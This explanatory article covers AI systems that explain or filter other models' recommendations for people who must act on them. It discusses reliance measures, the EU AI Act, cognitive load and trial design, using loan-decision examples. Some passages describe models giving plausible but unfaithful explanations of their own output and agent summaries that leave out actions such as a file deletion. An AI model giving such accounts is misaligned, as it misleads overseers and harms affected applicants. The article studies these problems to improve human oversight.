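# AI agents that explain or filter other AI systems' recommendations for people

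## What explainer and filter agents are and why people use them

An explainer agent is an AI system that describes or justifies another AI system's output to a person who has to act on it. A filter agent decides which of another system's outputs reach that person. Organisations put these agents between a model and a human decision because the model may produce more than its overseers have time to read, or output that only a specialist can follow.

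Consumer lending is a simple case. A loan officer opens an application and sees a prediction model's result, "not credit-worthy". Below it is a short explanation written by a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The explanation gives the applicant's missing credit history as the main reason, adds that the loan is large for the applicant's income, and mentions steady employment as a point in favour. The officer then approves or refuses the loan. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a test of a similar arrangement with 306 people, some of whom could ask a language model about the prediction.

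The prediction model is the *advising model*, the system whose recommendation, prediction or action needs explaining or filtering. The language model is the explainer agent. The officer is the *decision-maker*, who accepts or rejects the advising model's output. The explainer receives the advising model's result and, usually, some technical account of how the inputs contributed to it. It then sends text to the officer, who may send questions back. The officer typically sees neither the advising model's computation nor the material the explainer worked from, and so has little to check the explanation against except the application itself. The applicant takes no part in this exchange but is affected by the decision.

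The explainer in the loan case is a separate system, but a model can also explain itself, as when someone asks a chatbot why it recommended one product over another. Researchers also build models that read another model's internals, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output, and describe what they find in words. These arrangements can fail in different ways. A separate explainer has only the information it is given. A model explaining itself may give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what it computed. A model that reads internals has the relevant information but can still misinterpret it. Good results for one arrangement are therefore weak evidence about another.

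### Four designs

The paragraph on the loan officer's screen is a written explanation, the simplest design. The explainer receives one output, writes one text and stops. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (XAI means explainable AI), He and Martens (2026) give a language model a table showing how much each input affected the output and ask for at most ten sentences on the four inputs with the most effect. The limit keeps the text readable but excludes a fifth input, however relevant it is to the case.

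A question-and-answer explainer lets the decision-maker choose what to ask about, so what they learn depends on the questions they think of. A loan officer, for example, might ask what would have happened with a smaller loan. The explainer picks an explanation tool that fits the question, runs it on the advising model and writes up the result. TalkToModel, a dialogue system by Slack and colleagues, is an early example.

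People use summaries when the advising model is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. The agent's *trace* is the record of those steps, its tool calls (uses of other software) and its comments along the way. The trace of a long task can be far too long to read, so an explainer condenses it and a person judges the work from the summary. If the agent deleted a file and the summary doesn't mention it, the reader can't tell that anything is missing.

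Unlike the other designs, a filter acts before the decision-maker does, by passing an output, blocking it or sending it to a person. A bank could use a filter to pass clear approvals and refer doubtful ones to an officer, and a software company could use one to pick out the few agent actions that an engineer should look at. An officer who reads a poor explanation can still see the recommendation and object to it, but no one reviews an output that a filter wrongly passes.

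The designs all aim to reduce *cognitive load*, the demand that a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. They may not succeed, and using them may make people's decisions better or worse.

### Relying too much and too little

People can err with AI advice through *over-reliance*, which is accepting a wrong recommendation, or *under-reliance*, which is rejecting a right one. *Automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without weighing it, leads to over-reliance.

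Two rates measure the two errors separately. The *follow rate* is the share of recommendations that a person accepts, calculated separately for right and wrong recommendations. The *error-catching rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the person rejects, or one minus the follow rate on wrong ones. In an invented example, a model makes 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, a loan officer accepts 72 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The follow rates are 90% and 40%, the error-catching rate is 60%, and the officer decides 84 cases correctly (72 by accepting and 12 by rejecting). When the bank adds well-written explanations, the officer accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones. Under-reliance falls from 8 cases to 4, but the error-catching rate falls to 20%, and the officer decides only 80 cases correctly,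 the same number as if the bank had followed every recommendation.

In that example, the officer accepts 92 recommendations instead of 80, so a bank that tracked acceptance would conclude that the explanations were working. Surveys of trust can mislead in the same way, because more trust is an improvement only if people mainly place it in advice that deserves it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

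An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what produced the output, and *plausible* if it sounds right to its reader. It can have either property without the other. Suppose the advising model marked the applicant down mainly because of a postcode, but the explanation on the screen gives low income as the reason. Low income is a sensible ground for refusing a loan, so the officer finds the unfaithful explanation plausible and signs. An explanation that named the postcode would have sounded odd, which might have led the officer to question the refusal. A faithful explanation doesn't make the recommendation correct, since it may accurately describe how the model reached a bad prediction.

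Researchers often use "faithful" in a narrower sense, to mean that a written explanation matches the numbers it is based on. These numbers are usually a *feature attribution*, which gives how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. He and Martens use SHAP, a widely used attribution method, and check whether the text ranks the inputs correctly by importance, gives the right direction for each influence and quotes the right values. In one of their examples, drawn from data on students, the language model swapped the ranking of two inputs, reversed the direction of a third and misquoted a number, all in fluent prose. The test catches such errors, but it assumes that the SHAP table describes the prediction model correctly, so a text can pass even if the table is misleading.

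### From engineers' tools to translators

Feature attribution is one of several explanation tools that researchers developed as prediction models became too complex to read directly. Each handles one kind of question. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, gives the smallest change to an application that would have reversed the result. These tools typically produce a chart or a table of numbers, which suits an engineer looking for a fault in a model.

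Loan officers are not engineers, and according to He and Martens, researchers were already arguing by 2017 that the field's technical focus limited what lay users could understand. One response was the dashboard, which puts several explanation tools in separate tabs for people to choose from. But He and colleagues point out that not everyone has the background to benefit from such explanations, or can say what they want to know and find the tool that answers it.

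Language models offered another way around the problem because they can turn a table into a paragraph with little or no human effort and, in conversation, match a loosely worded question to a tool. Some researchers went further and had the language model write the explanation directly, without a technical tool. Critics objected that this introduces errors of faithfulness that are hard to control, and much of the later work, including that of He and Martens, uses the language model only to translate a tool's output into narrative. The case for doing so draws on research in science communication that describes stories as accessible, engaging and persuasive. Persuasiveness is an odd goal here, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation does harm.

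### What European law requires

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to explainers, one protecting the quality of human oversight and the other protecting the person affected by a decision. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products under Annex I.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, which covers oversight, requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that its human overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. It does not call for a language-model explainer, but it does refer to interpretation tools, and an explainer agent is an obvious candidate.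 However, a provider that adds fluent explanations to help overseers interpret the output might also strengthen their automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what this mention of automation bias means in law. They find the awareness requirement hard to enforce and fault the Act for concentrating on providers, which does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the loan case, the bank controls much of the context, including the number of files per day and whether an officer who overrules the model has to write a justification.

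According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person such as the applicant can demand an explanation from the deployer, here the bank, if such a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

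The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the sections that contain Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the postponement covers creditworthiness assessment and attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

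Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left this general application date in place. The article's present effect is less clear, because the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rule for classifying systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. In addition, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a plain reading, a bank that has used the same scoring model since 2025 may owe its applicants nothing under Article 86 for now.

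Applicants for credit have other rights in the meantime. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports a ruling under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that whoever is responsible for the data processing must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which personal data went into the decision and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court said it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is what a counterfactual explanation does. Because the description must cover what was "actually applied", it has to be faithful to the real decision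 process, and a readable paragraph that gave the wrong reasons would presumably not comply.

The EU's consumer credit directive also lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness by processing personal data automatically. That intervention includes a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer. Member states have had to apply their national versions since 20 November 2026, according to Lawplayer's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48*.

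An explainer or filter can also be a high-risk system itself. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples, deals mostly with tools that read applications and case files, so it applies only by analogy to tools that read another model's output. A system that flags benefit applications for a fraud check is high-risk, because the flag determines who faces delay and scrutiny. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's eligibility is also high-risk. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt, and so is a tool that summarises medical reports for the person deciding on healthcare benefits. The Commission exempts the summariser partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding, although a busy case handler may well use the summary to avoid that review.

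## How explanations change the mental effort of a decision

A case handler who reads a summary instead of the medical reports does less work. Whether that is an improvement depends on which work the summary removes. It may be the search through forty pages for one test result, or it may be the judgement that the handler is there to make.

### Limited working memory

Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988, assumes that people can hold only a little in mind while they think. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, put the limit at about four "chunks" when people can't rehearse them. A chunk is anything a person can treat as a single item, so an experienced loan officer may see one pattern where a trainee sees five separate facts. According to the theory, exceeding the limit causes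 thinking to break down rather than merely slow.

Sweller and his colleagues distinguished the effort that belongs to a task from the effort that its presentation causes. To judge whether an applicant can repay a loan, an officer has to weigh income, debts and history together, however the screen is laid out. Remembering a figure from one tab while reading another is effort caused by the presentation, and a good explainer agent can remove it. The agent can reduce the effort of the task itself only by doing some of the officer's thinking, for instance by choosing which facts matter, so the decision then depends partly on how well it chooses.

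### Measuring mental effort

Researchers usually measure mental effort with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that 522 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire between 2006 and 2024.

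People fill in the questionnaire from memory, and the overall score can stay level while its parts move in opposite directions. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), 13 people used an AI assistant that adapted its answers to their expertise and gave novices longer ones. Their average rating for mental demand rose from 5.00 to 5.31, while effort fell from 4.53 to 4.38. Scores can also change because different people answer each time. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that load in a group of emergency departments fell from 72.1 to 31.9 after an AI note-taking tool was introduced, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey beforehand and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people. When a recommendation comes with an explanation, a low score can mean either that the person found the recommendation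 easy to check or that they didn't check it.

Time is easier to record, but it is just as ambiguous a measure of mental effort. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed clinicians as they made diagnoses with AI advice. They attributed three recorded times above 300 seconds to lapses in attention and replaced those times with averages, although a clinician thinking through a hard case could take just as long.

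Pupils widen when people think hard, so an eye tracker can follow effort continuously without interrupting anyone. But pupils also respond to stress and screen brightness, and their size doesn't show whether a person is trying to understand an explanation or find fault with it. Conklin and colleagues report that systems combining several bodily signals can estimate mental load with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but they consider the necessary sensors impractical for their own setting, a submarine's control room.

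### Load under different kinds of explanation

The way an explanation is presented affects how hard a decision feels. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues, 22 clinicians each diagnosed 40 lung cases, with the AI's reasons shown in one of four formats. Average NASA-TLX workload scores were 6.87 for a decision tree, 7.34 for a table, 7.92 for highlighted text and 8.35 for a flowchart. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, but it was above 95% for all of them, which left little room for improvement. More clinicians preferred highlighted text than any other format, and they trusted it most, even though it produced the second-highest workload. When the researchers made the AI less reliable, the clinicians took about 14 seconds longer per case, perhaps because they checked more, but the workload they reported did not change significantly.

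That experiment had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations reduce effort. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) offers better evidence. Its 213 participants used software that proposes which settings to try next, and they rated their workload in a baseline phase and in a phase with one of three kinds of explanation. Mental demand fell with every kind (from 64.1 to 59.4 out of 100 for explanations in the form of rules), and overall load did not differ between the kinds. Practice may account for part of the fall.

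Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 clinicians reading breast scans an AI's diagnosis, then added probabilities, then the tumour's suspected location, and finally areas of high and low confidence. Mental demand did not change significantly at any stage, but stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale when the location was added. All the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the explanations from that of fatigue or practice.

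Written explanations can also add to the mental burden. In Chen, Luo and Sra's *Engaging with AI* (2025), 108 people planned meals for someone with diabetes, using one of six decision aids. The 18 who received text explanations rated the system as more complex afterwards (5.78, up from 5.11) and more reliable. The researchers also calculated an "information load" for each aid, but this describes the material and doesn't measure anyone's effort. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, includes research in which showing several explanations at once raised cognitive load. By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) associates counterfactual explanations with lower cognitive load and greater reliance when the AI was right, though only in a post hoc analysis.

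These effects are mostly small and vary with the task and the format. Most were found with charts, highlights and prepared text, so they provide little evidence about a language model that explains another system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) studies that arrangement, with a language model describing explanation charts in prose. It suggests that the prose may reduce cognitive load, but its research questions concern how well people felt they understood the system and how much they trusted it.

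### Reading, checking and staying alert

A load score covers everything a person did during a task, but an explanation affects three kinds of effort that can change independently: reading the explanation, checking the recommendation, and staying alert. Reading often takes the least effort. The two clinicians interviewed for *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart and a little over 30 seconds on the slowest type of explanation, although a conversation with an explainer can take much longer. Checking means comparing the recommendation with evidence from outside the explanation, such as an applicant's bank statements. Staying alert means paying enough attention to each case to notice the one that needs checking, which gets harder over a day in which nearly every case is fine.

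Suppose a loan officer has 100 cases and needs 3 minutes to decide each one from the file, or 300 minutes in all. The bank then adds explanations that take 30 seconds each to read. The officer reads all 100 explanations in 50 minutes and spends another 75 fully checking the 25 cases that look doubtful, which reduces the total to 125 minutes.

Skipping the other 75 cases is safe only if none of them contains an error. If 10 of the 100 recommendations are wrong and their explanations sound as good as the rest, the officer is in effect picking cases to check at random. On average, the officer will check 2 or 3 of the wrong recommendations and let 7 or 8 through. Reading every explanation and still checking every case would take 350 minutes, longer than checking them all without explanations, so all the time saved in this example comes from skipping checks.

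An explanation is far more useful if it shortens the check itself. If it pointed to the deciding line in the bank statement and each check then took one minute, the officer could read and check all 100 cases in 150 minutes.

Many people decide what to check by whether it looks doubtful. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a language model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. Some of those who verified selectively checked only answers that seemed wrong, unclear or strange. People who do this can miss a wrong answer if an explainer makes it sound ordinary.

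### When people decide to check

In one influential account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from a right answer, usually without calculating it consciously, and accept the AI's answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) use this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations left over-reliance unchanged. They argue that checking the explanation in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task.

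Researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Showing the path made no notable difference to over-reliance in small mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

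When the explanation gave the path as a list of words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but readers had to keep their place in it while tracing the route. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze instead of 1 cent. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after the point where the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

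Every wrong suggestion in these maze studies came with a path that crossed a wall, so anyone who looked closely enough could see the error. Few real decisions are so easy to check. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) compare mazes to mathematical problems that are slow to solve but quick to check, and argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they allow such a check. An explanation of a loan refusal generally doesn't allow one. An officer can confirm that the applicant has no credit history, but that doesn't show that the applicant would fail to repay. Even in a maze, the check can be inconclusive, because an invalid path doesn't rule out a valid one elsewhere.

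Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with the AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when given only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so hindsight may have influenced it. If they are right, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning matters much less for catching an error in a single case than researchers have assumed, though it would still matter to an applicant who is owed the real reason for a refusal.

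Later experiments partly support the effort account. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that people default to accepting the AI's recommendation when the rewards for checking it are too low, even where their own judgement would have been better. More targeted bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI but also raised cognitive load, and people completed fewer tasks.

Other results are harder to explain this way. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of them wrong. Some people also saw the model's stated uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, so the model was explaining its own answers. These people did fewer web searches and followed fewer links, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. They seem to have relied on the uncertainty display instead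 of checking the answers. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports the opposite effect in two experiments on route-finding and spelling, where partial explanations that left readers some of the work reduced over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues can accommodate findings like this by treating forced thinking as a change in the effort required, but such a flexible account is harder to prove wrong.

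### Vigilance when the model is usually right

The benefit of checking also depends on how often the advising model is wrong. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, two professors at the Wharton business school, argue that keeping people vigilant costs more as AI becomes more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative calls this the "human-AI contracting paradox" in its summary of their work.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a bank pays its officer *w* for each correct final decision, checking the model's recommendation takes effort the officer values at *c*, and the model is wrong with probability *p*. An officer who checks always gets the case right and gains *w* − *c*. One who accepts every recommendation gains (1 − *p*)*w* on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile for the officer only if *w* is greater than *c*/*p*. If a check takes €1 worth of effort and the model is wrong 10% of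 the time, the bank must pay more than €10 per correct decision to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1% it must pay more than €100, and it pays this on nearly every case, including the many where the check finds no error.

Paying only for caught errors would be cheaper, but the bank would have to know which recommendations were wrong. If an officer overrules the model and refuses a loan, no one finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. According to the Wharton summary, an organisation might rationally respond to the paradox by delaying adoption, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary recommends systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds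 that workers decide how much effort to make based partly on mistaken beliefs about how capable the AI is.

A more accurate model can produce better results even when people check it less. If a model is wrong 1% of the time and nobody checks it, one error gets through per 100 cases, compared with four for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and whose overseer catches 60% of its errors. But reduced checking matters most where a single rare error can do serious harm. The loss of attention can also outweigh the gain in accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with high-quality AI grew careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

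Paying people can make them willing to check, but it may not keep them attentive. Conklin and colleagues cite automation research in which operators grew more complacent when they had several tasks at once and when the machine's reliability stayed constant.

Overseeing an AI agent combines this problem with a heavy load on working memory. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that to approve an agent's next action properly, a person must judge it as an expert in the task would and anticipate unintended effects, while keeping track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions. That is more than four things to hold in mind, often scattered across the screen, and the researchers argue that current interfaces are not designed to support it. People who face one approval request after another may stop reading them closely, a problem known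 as approval fatigue.

This position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new measurement of mental load. It connects the problem to what Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

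## How to tell whether an explanation improves decisions

An explanation improves decisions if people get more cases right with it than without it. Whether they do depends on how often the advising model is right, and on how often people follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

### The accuracy of a yes-or-no decision

A loan officer who can only approve or refuse makes a correct decision either by accepting a right recommendation or by rejecting a wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, F_right the follow rate on right recommendations and F_wrong the follow rate on wrong ones. Then

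accuracy = *p* × F_right + (1 − *p*) × (1 − F_wrong)

where 1 − F_wrong is the error-catching rate. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, divide accuracy into the same two parts. The formula holds only when there are two options. With three or more, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and then choose another wrong answer.

Take an invented bank whose model is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, its officers accept 85% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 95% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. For 100 applications, this gives:

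| | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 76 |
| With explanations | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| Always following the model | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Accuracy rises by three points, but only because the bank's officers reject fewer correct recommendations. They now catch 15% of the model's errors instead of 40%, and the bank would do slightly better by following every recommendation. A bank that looked only at the rise in accuracy would keep the explanations.

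The explanations raise F_right by 0.10 and F_wrong by 0.25, so they change accuracy by 0.10*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*). This means they raise accuracy only if *p* is above 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. With a model that is right only 60% of the time, accuracy would fall from 67% to 63%. A bank could therefore introduce explanations that help at first, then find that they do harm after a recession makes its model less reliable, even though its officers behave exactly as before.

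Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Per 100 cases, officers who see explanations reject eight fewer correct recommendations but accept five more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong recommendation costs the bank more than 1.6 times as much as rejecting a correct one, the explanations lose the bank money.

### Reliance and decision quality

Researchers use "reliance" for what people do with advice and "decision quality" for how their decisions turn out. Very different reliance can produce the same quality. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people choosing between two options who accept half of a model's recommendations at random. If the model is right 70% of the time, half of these people's decisions are correct. One explanation might make people so cautious that they accept only 30 recommendations in 100, all of them right, and reject all 30 wrong ones. Another might make people so compliant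 that they accept 90, including all 30 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases.

Following more recommendations can make people more accurate without improving their judgement. People who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones accept both at the same rate, and if the model is right more than half the time, accepting more makes them more accurate. It therefore helps to compare how often people follow right recommendations with how often they follow wrong ones. At the invented bank, the gap between these rates shrinks from 25 percentage points to 10 when the officers get explanations, so they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

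Measuring reliance alone can also mislead. With explanations, the bank's officers do worse than the model alone, which suggests they should accept more of its advice. But 17 of their 21 mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests they should accept less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace contradictions like this to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which mixes up two problems. One is siding with the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other is siding with it in the wrong cases.

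To separate how often people rely on an AI from how well they choose when to rely on it, researchers looked only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed. They compared people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who sides with the AI equally often but chooses the best cases for doing so. When they reanalysed an experiment that used law school admission test questions, they found that people relied on the AI somewhat too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions, which a general warning to trust it less would have done little to fix.

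A single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented, but people rejected 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without. Questionnaires cannot replace observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

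### Deciding before seeing the advice

An officer may accept a wrong recommendation because the model changed their mind or because they had already reached the same wrong conclusion. The follow rate is the same in both cases. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide first, then show them the advice and let them revise their answer. This procedure allows two further measures, both of which leave out cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start:

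- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose two officers each receive 20 wrong recommendations and accept 17 of them, so both have an error-catching rate of 15%. Before seeing the recommendations, Officer A had made the same mistake as the model in 12 cases and was right in the other 8, but gave up 5 of those correct answers. Officer B was right in all 20 cases and gave up 17 correct answers. Relative self-reliance, the share of initially correct answers an officer keeps, is 38% (3 of 8) for Officer A and 15% (3 of 20) for Officer B. The advice did much more damage to Officer B's decisions,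 although the error-catching rates are identical.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often each situation comes up.

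Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many workplaces people see the recommendation straight away. A bank that plans to show officers the recommendation together with the file would learn more from a trial that does the same, even though the trial couldn't show whether the recommendation persuaded officers or they would have made the same decision without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes competing views of what counts as appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether the measures are valid across different fields.

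### What an explanation can add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an explanation computed from a case and a model's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both. This reasoner knows how cases, predictions and outcomes are statistically related and always picks the action with the best expected result. A loan officer, for example, usually has the applicant's file and the model's prediction. An ideal officer could work out from these anything the explanation implies about the applicant. If the file contains everything the model used, the officer doesn't need the prediction either.

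Real officers overlook things, and an explanation can help by getting them to use information they already have. The proof also doesn't cover an explainer agent that brings in new facts, such as a bankruptcy record it has looked up. Such a fact may help the officer whether or not the explanation is useful for understanding the model.

How much an explanation could add depends on how much room people have to improve. Suppose, as a simplification, that the invented bank would be right 70% of the time if it approved everyone, and 88% of the time if it made ideal use of its files. The files can then add at most 18 points. Officers who see the prediction without an explanation already reach 76%, which leaves 12 points for an explanation to add, and the explanations in the example add 3. If the officers had already been at 87%, even a perfect explanation could hardly have improved their accuracy,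 and a trial that found no effect would be weak evidence about the explanation's quality.

Guo and colleagues estimated these quantities for two earlier studies. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were bad at it without explanations, and explanations helped. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and accuracy barely changed. The researchers recommend running a pilot without explanations to find out what information people miss, then choosing explanations that supply it.

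In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw a SHAP table that highlighted the inputs giving the model information missing from people's own guesses. Seeing the prediction reduced this group's average error by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for people shown an ordinary SHAP table and 6.0 for people shown no explanation. The researchers had disguised two of the inputs so that people couldn't interpret them, which guaranteed that the model had information the participants lacked. With an equally accurate model that didn't use those two inputs, the error of people shown the highlighted table fell by only 5.3 points.

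A model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues, in more general terms, that what matters is the joint value of the model's and the person's information, and that a model can improve on a benchmark without adding much to what its user already knows.

This work also challenges Fok and Weld's view that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't help people verify it. A note that the model is often wrong can lead an officer to give more weight to what they know about the applicant, although it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is wrong. The two positions are closer than they seem, because an officer who takes the note seriously still needs a way to find out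 which recommendations are wrong.

### Designing a trial

A sound trial compares four arms. Researchers randomly assign people to decide alone, with the AI's recommendation only, or with the recommendation and an explanation. The fourth arm is the AI alone, which needs no participants because researchers can score its recommendations on the same cases.

The effect of the explanation is the difference between the group that sees the prediction with an explanation and the group that sees only the prediction. If researchers compared people who had explanations only with people who decided alone, they would also credit the explanation with the prediction's effect. The AI-alone arm shows whether involving a person improves on the model. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, when an AI is more accurate than people, those who use it often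 do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. At the invented bank, a trial without this arm would show the rise from 76% to 79% but not the 80% that the model achieves unaided.

People can also beat the AI by luck, especially in a short trial. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who sees ten recommendations, seven of them right, and accepts seven at random has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. In some trials, though, people have almost no chance of beating it. In their 2024 reanalysis of the fake-review study, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the AI was so consistently better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from knowing the participants' own answers.

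The fake-review study included a control that other trials could copy, in which some participants saw highlights on randomly chosen words. Guo and colleagues calculate that accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with random highlights and 10 with real ones. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the presence of an explanation rather than its content. A trial of an explainer agent could include a similar control group that reads fluent text that contains nothing specific to the case.

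Researchers have to set up the explainer in the trial the same way it will be set up in use. If a model explains its own recommendations, asking for an explanation may change what it recommends, so researchers should generate the two together and hide the explanation from the prediction-only group. If a separate system writes the explanations, they can generate the recommendations first and add the explanations without changing them. They should also keep the explainer's mistakes, because a trial that uses only hand-corrected explanations tests a better explainer than people will get.

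To calculate the two follow rates, researchers need cases with known answers, including enough where the recommendation is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues had a model that classified 86% of hotel reviews correctly, but they chose the 16 reviews for their trial so that each participant saw eight wrong recommendations. A random selection would have contained about two.

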